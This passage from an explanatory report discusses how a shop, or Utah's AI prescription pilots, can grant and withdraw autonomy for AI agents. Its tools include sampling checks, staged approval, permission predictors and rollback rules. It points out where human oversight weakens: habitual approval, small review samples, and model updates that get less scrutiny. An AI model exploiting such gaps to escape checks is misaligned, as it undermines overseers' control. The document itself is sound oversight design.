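3. The shop counts the errors each week, out of 100 checks. If there are four or more, it brings back approval for the refunds that went wrong.
4. Once the agent pays phone refunds alone, the clerk also checks four of those a day, so that phones get a fresh record of 60 cases every three weeks.

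If the error rate stays at 1%, the third step gives a false alarm in 1.8% of weeks, or about once a year. If the rate jumps to 5%, there is a 74% chance of an alarm in the first week and a 93% chance by the end of the second.

A larger sample would find the problem sooner but cost more every day. If the error rate jumps from 1% to 5% once a year, the shop loses an extra $1,920 a day after each jump until the alarm goes off. The table assumes 250 working days, an alarm at four errors per 100 checks, and a clerk who spots every error.

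| Checks a day | Cost of checks per year | Average working days until the alarm | Extra loss before the alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | $7,500 | 13.5 | $25,900 | $33,400 |
| 20 | $15,000 | 6.7 | $12,900 | $27,900 |
| 40 | $30,000 | 3.4 | $6,500 | $36,500 |

Precision depends on how many refunds the clerk checks and hardly at all on what share of the total they are. Twenty checks cover 2.5% of the 800 refunds, but a smaller shop whose agent pays 40 refunds a day would have to check half of them to learn as much.

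Sampling often misses rare problems. If a new kind of fraud affects one refund in 1,000, a week's sample has about a 10% chance of including a case. The $500 rule limits what such a fraud can cost before it is found.

### Utah's prescription pilots

Utah has built this kind of staged release into its agreements with medical AI companies. In October 2026 it allowed an AI system from Nolla Health to write new acne prescriptions, as Bruce reported in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (2026). The system may prescribe only low-risk treatments that patients apply to the skin, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*. "Hard stops" block or escalate patients outside its limits, such as minors, pregnant women and people with severe acne.

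ABC News' *Utah medical company announces 'AI-powered prescriptions'* (2026) describes three stages for giving an AI system more autonomy over prescriptions. For the first 100 patients, two physicians independently approve every prescription before the patient gets it. In the second stage, which covers up to 500 patients, the system issues prescriptions directly and a physician reviews every case afterwards, at least once a week. In the third, a physician reviews 10% of prescriptions each month, plus every case with an escalation or a side effect. Moving up a stage requires 95% agreement with physicians, no serious adverse events and the state's written approval.

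The state's earlier pilots only renew prescriptions that a clinician has already written. The first, with the company Doctronic, covered 191 common drugs. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) set out longer stages for it than the acne pilot has. A later pilot, with Legion Health, covers psychiatric drugs and has the strictest published targets. According to the office, physicians must agree with more than 98% of its first 250 decisions and more than 99% of the next 1,000.

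| | New acne prescriptions | Doctronic's renewals, as first agreed |
|---|---|---|
| Physicians approve before issue | First 100 patients | First 250 patients |
| Physicians review every case afterwards | Up to 500 patients | Next 1,000 patients |
| Later checks | 10% a month | 5% to 10% a month |
| Error rate after a clean first stage | Under 3% | Under 1.2% |
| Error rate after two clean stages | Under 0.6% (500 cases) | Under 0.24% (1,250 cases) |

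The last two rows use the 3/n rule, which applies only when physicians find no errors. The acne pilot doesn't require zero errors, and with 95 agreements in the first 100 cases, the true rate of disagreement could still be about 10%. A run without serious harm is also weak evidence of safety when serious harm is rare. If one patient in 1,000 had a serious reaction, there would be a 61% chance of seeing none among 500 patients.

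The acne system writes new prescriptions but needs a shorter record than Doctronic, which renews old ones. The acne system treats one condition with a few mild drugs, so its 100 cases are fairly alike, whereas Doctronic's first 250 cases could have averaged little more than one per drug. Utah later fixed this by requiring 250 prescriptions for each group of medications before that group can move to the second stage, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy.

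Nolla's medical adviser told KSL that the company had also tested more than 10,000 cases beforehand (*Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments*). Those tests may have found many faults, but they can't show how the system performs with live patients.

The third stage could review too few cases. If the acne service treats 200 patients a month, a 10% sample is 20 cases, and finding no errors in them rules out only error rates above 14%. A fixed minimum number of cases would be safer than a percentage.

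Whether Doctronic's early results would meet the acne pilot's 95% standard depends on what counts as an error. According to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*, physicians agreed with 91% of the renewals that the AI recommended in the first five months. In the other cases, they wanted more information, and a second physician reviewed the case. The figure rises to 97% if a renewal counts as appropriate when either physician accepted it.

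The 97% is probably too high, because the second review could only raise it. Nobody reports having a second physician review the cases where the first had agreed, and some of those renewals may have been mistakes too. The 91% may be too low, since physicians also disagree among themselves. The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI* presentation reports that reviewers agreed with the AI as often as they agreed with each other. Having two physicians judge every case independently, as the acne pilot does at first, avoids the problem. The refund desk could do this for a sample of cases and decide beforehand how to count a split decision.

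The physicians who supplied these results worked for Doctronic, and the state has started an independent review. Utah does seem willing to hold a company back, since physicians were still approving every renewal seven months into the partnership.

### Earned trust or habit

Most users of AI agents keep no such record and decide for themselves when to stop approving each action. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examines how they do this in Claude Code. New users let the agent run with full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, as The Decoder reports in *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*. Users with about 750 sessions did so over 40% of the time. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of its turns compared with 5% for new users.

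Anthropic interprets the gradual shift towards automatic approval as a "steady accumulation of trust". It interprets the interruptions as a change of strategy, from approving each step to watching the work and stepping in when something goes wrong. If users had stopped paying attention, they would presumably interrupt less.

But some of the rise in interruptions would happen even if nobody became more watchful. Once users switch approvals off, they can no longer stop the agent by answering "no" to a step, so they have to interrupt it. The experienced group may also be more trusting because people who distrusted the agent gave up long before their 750th session. Anthropic adds that manual approval is the default, so part of the shift away from it may just be users adjusting the product to their preferences.

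The agent's longest uninterrupted runs also grew from under 25 minutes in October 2025 to over 45 in January 2026, without sharp jumps when new models came out. Anthropic takes this as evidence that better models were not the only cause. The pattern also fits rather well with users trusting the agent out of habit, since trust based on its accuracy should have risen most after a better model arrived.

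To tell earned trust from habit, researchers would need to know whether users give an agent more freedom in the kinds of work it has done well, and take it back after a mistake. The published figures don't show whether users do this. In the study's data from customers who build their own agents on Anthropic's models, people had some oversight of 87% of tool calls in simple tasks but 67% in complex ones. A policy based on the agent's record would more likely give complex tasks more oversight than simple ones, although complex tasks aren't always riskier and may have too many steps to approve one by one.

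For the refund desk, it is safer to assume that people approve requests out of habit. Resilient Cyber's *The Human in the Loop Illusion* cites the study alongside a 93% approval rate for permission prompts. Someone who approves nearly every request will find the prompts pointless whether or not the agent deserves that approval.

### Predicting what a person would allow

A system could also learn from past answers and stop asking questions whose answers it can predict. In *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, Wu, Yang and colleagues asked 205 people which personal data an imagined assistant should share in various situations. To predict such choices, they combined a language model that saw some of a person's earlier choices with a method that draws on the choices of similar people.

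The system predicted 85.1% of decisions correctly. Its accuracy was 66.9% without any of the person's own history, and one to four past queries added 10.8%. Accuracy rose to 94.4% when it made only high-confidence predictions, but this left part of the data without a prediction. An assistant could use such a system to ask only about the uncertain cases.

These figures measure how well the system matches people's choices, but those choices may be poor. Participants often granted too much access or too little. In Yan's experiment, people who wrote rules approved many requests of a kind they had earlier said the assistant should never carry out. A predictor trained on their clicks would allow many of these actions, while one trained on their earlier answers would forbid them.

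A careless clerk at the refund desk makes the problem worse. Suppose she approves 194 of the day's 200 doubtful refunds, although 34 are wrong. A predictor that always predicts approval would match her decisions 97% of the time and stop none of the errors. If the shop then added the predicted approvals to the training data, the next version would be even more confident. Learning from similar users could also spread one person's careless habits to others.

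The shop should therefore train a predictor on checked outcomes, using only answers from clerks who do well on seeded cases and leaving out automatic approvals. Even a good prediction is only an estimate of what the manager would say, so it can't authorize an apology voucher. It could help the manager write a standing rule for vouchers, which the manager would have to approve.

### Taking autonomy back

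A record is evidence about a particular agent doing particular work. When either changes, the shop should treat some of the record as out of date.

| What happens | What the shop does | What restores autonomy |
|---|---|---|
| The agent pays a card that the rules forbid | Stops all payments, because the gate has failed | A repaired gate that passes its tests again |
| A week's sample has four or more errors | Brings back approval for the types of refund that went wrong | A new record for each of those types |
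| The shop wants to install a new model version | Lets the new version make proposals while the old one does the work | A check of the cases where the two versions differ |
| The agent gets a new tool | Requires approval for every use of it | A record long enough for the tool's error cost |
| Claims for one product double in a week | Brings back approval for that product | A clean record on the new claims |

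A single error should be enough to withdraw autonomy only when it breaks a rule or does serious harm. An ordinary wrong refund doesn't qualify. The agent makes about eight a day among the 800 it pays without approval, and the shop has already accepted that cost. Utah has a similar rule for severe adverse events. Companies must report one within 24 hours, and a physician must again approve every prescription.

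Model updates are easy to overlook because the product may look the same. TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* describes a commentary in which Michelle Mello, a Stanford health policy scholar, warned that once an organisation has accepted an AI system, the vendor may be able to change it significantly with less scrutiny than it got at the start.

The shop doesn't have to begin again from nothing with each version. Whenever the new version is wrong, either the old one was wrong too or the two disagreed, so

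new error rate ≤ old error rate + rate of disagreement

If the old version is wrong in 1% of the 800 refunds and the new one proposes something different in 16 of them (2%), the new version's error rate on those 800 refunds is at most 3%. A clerk can check the 16 differences for $48 and find out which version was right in each. The comparison should run for at least several days, since one day's refunds may not include the cases where the new version does badly.

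Fraudsters can deliberately change the mix of cases, because they will send more of whatever claims the agent pays without review. The shop can watch for errors and for sudden changes in the products, amounts and reasons in the claims.

Withdrawing autonomy should be faster than granting it. The gate can restore approval requirements automatically when one of these conditions occurs, but only the manager should be able to remove those requirements, and the agent should have no access to the setting. The shop also should not reward anyone for a low escalation rate. Utah writes its agreements so that a company gains nothing by escalating less.

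The shop also has to be able to withdraw autonomy in practice. Requiring approval again for all 800 refunds would add 53 hours of reviewing a day, and tired clerks would probably approve most of them. Requiring it only for phone refunds would add 80 minutes. The shop should therefore withdraw autonomy only for the affected types of refund where it can, and keep the previous model version ready to use. If the agent is failing on every type and no earlier version is available, the shop will have to hold refunds and tell customers to expect a delay.
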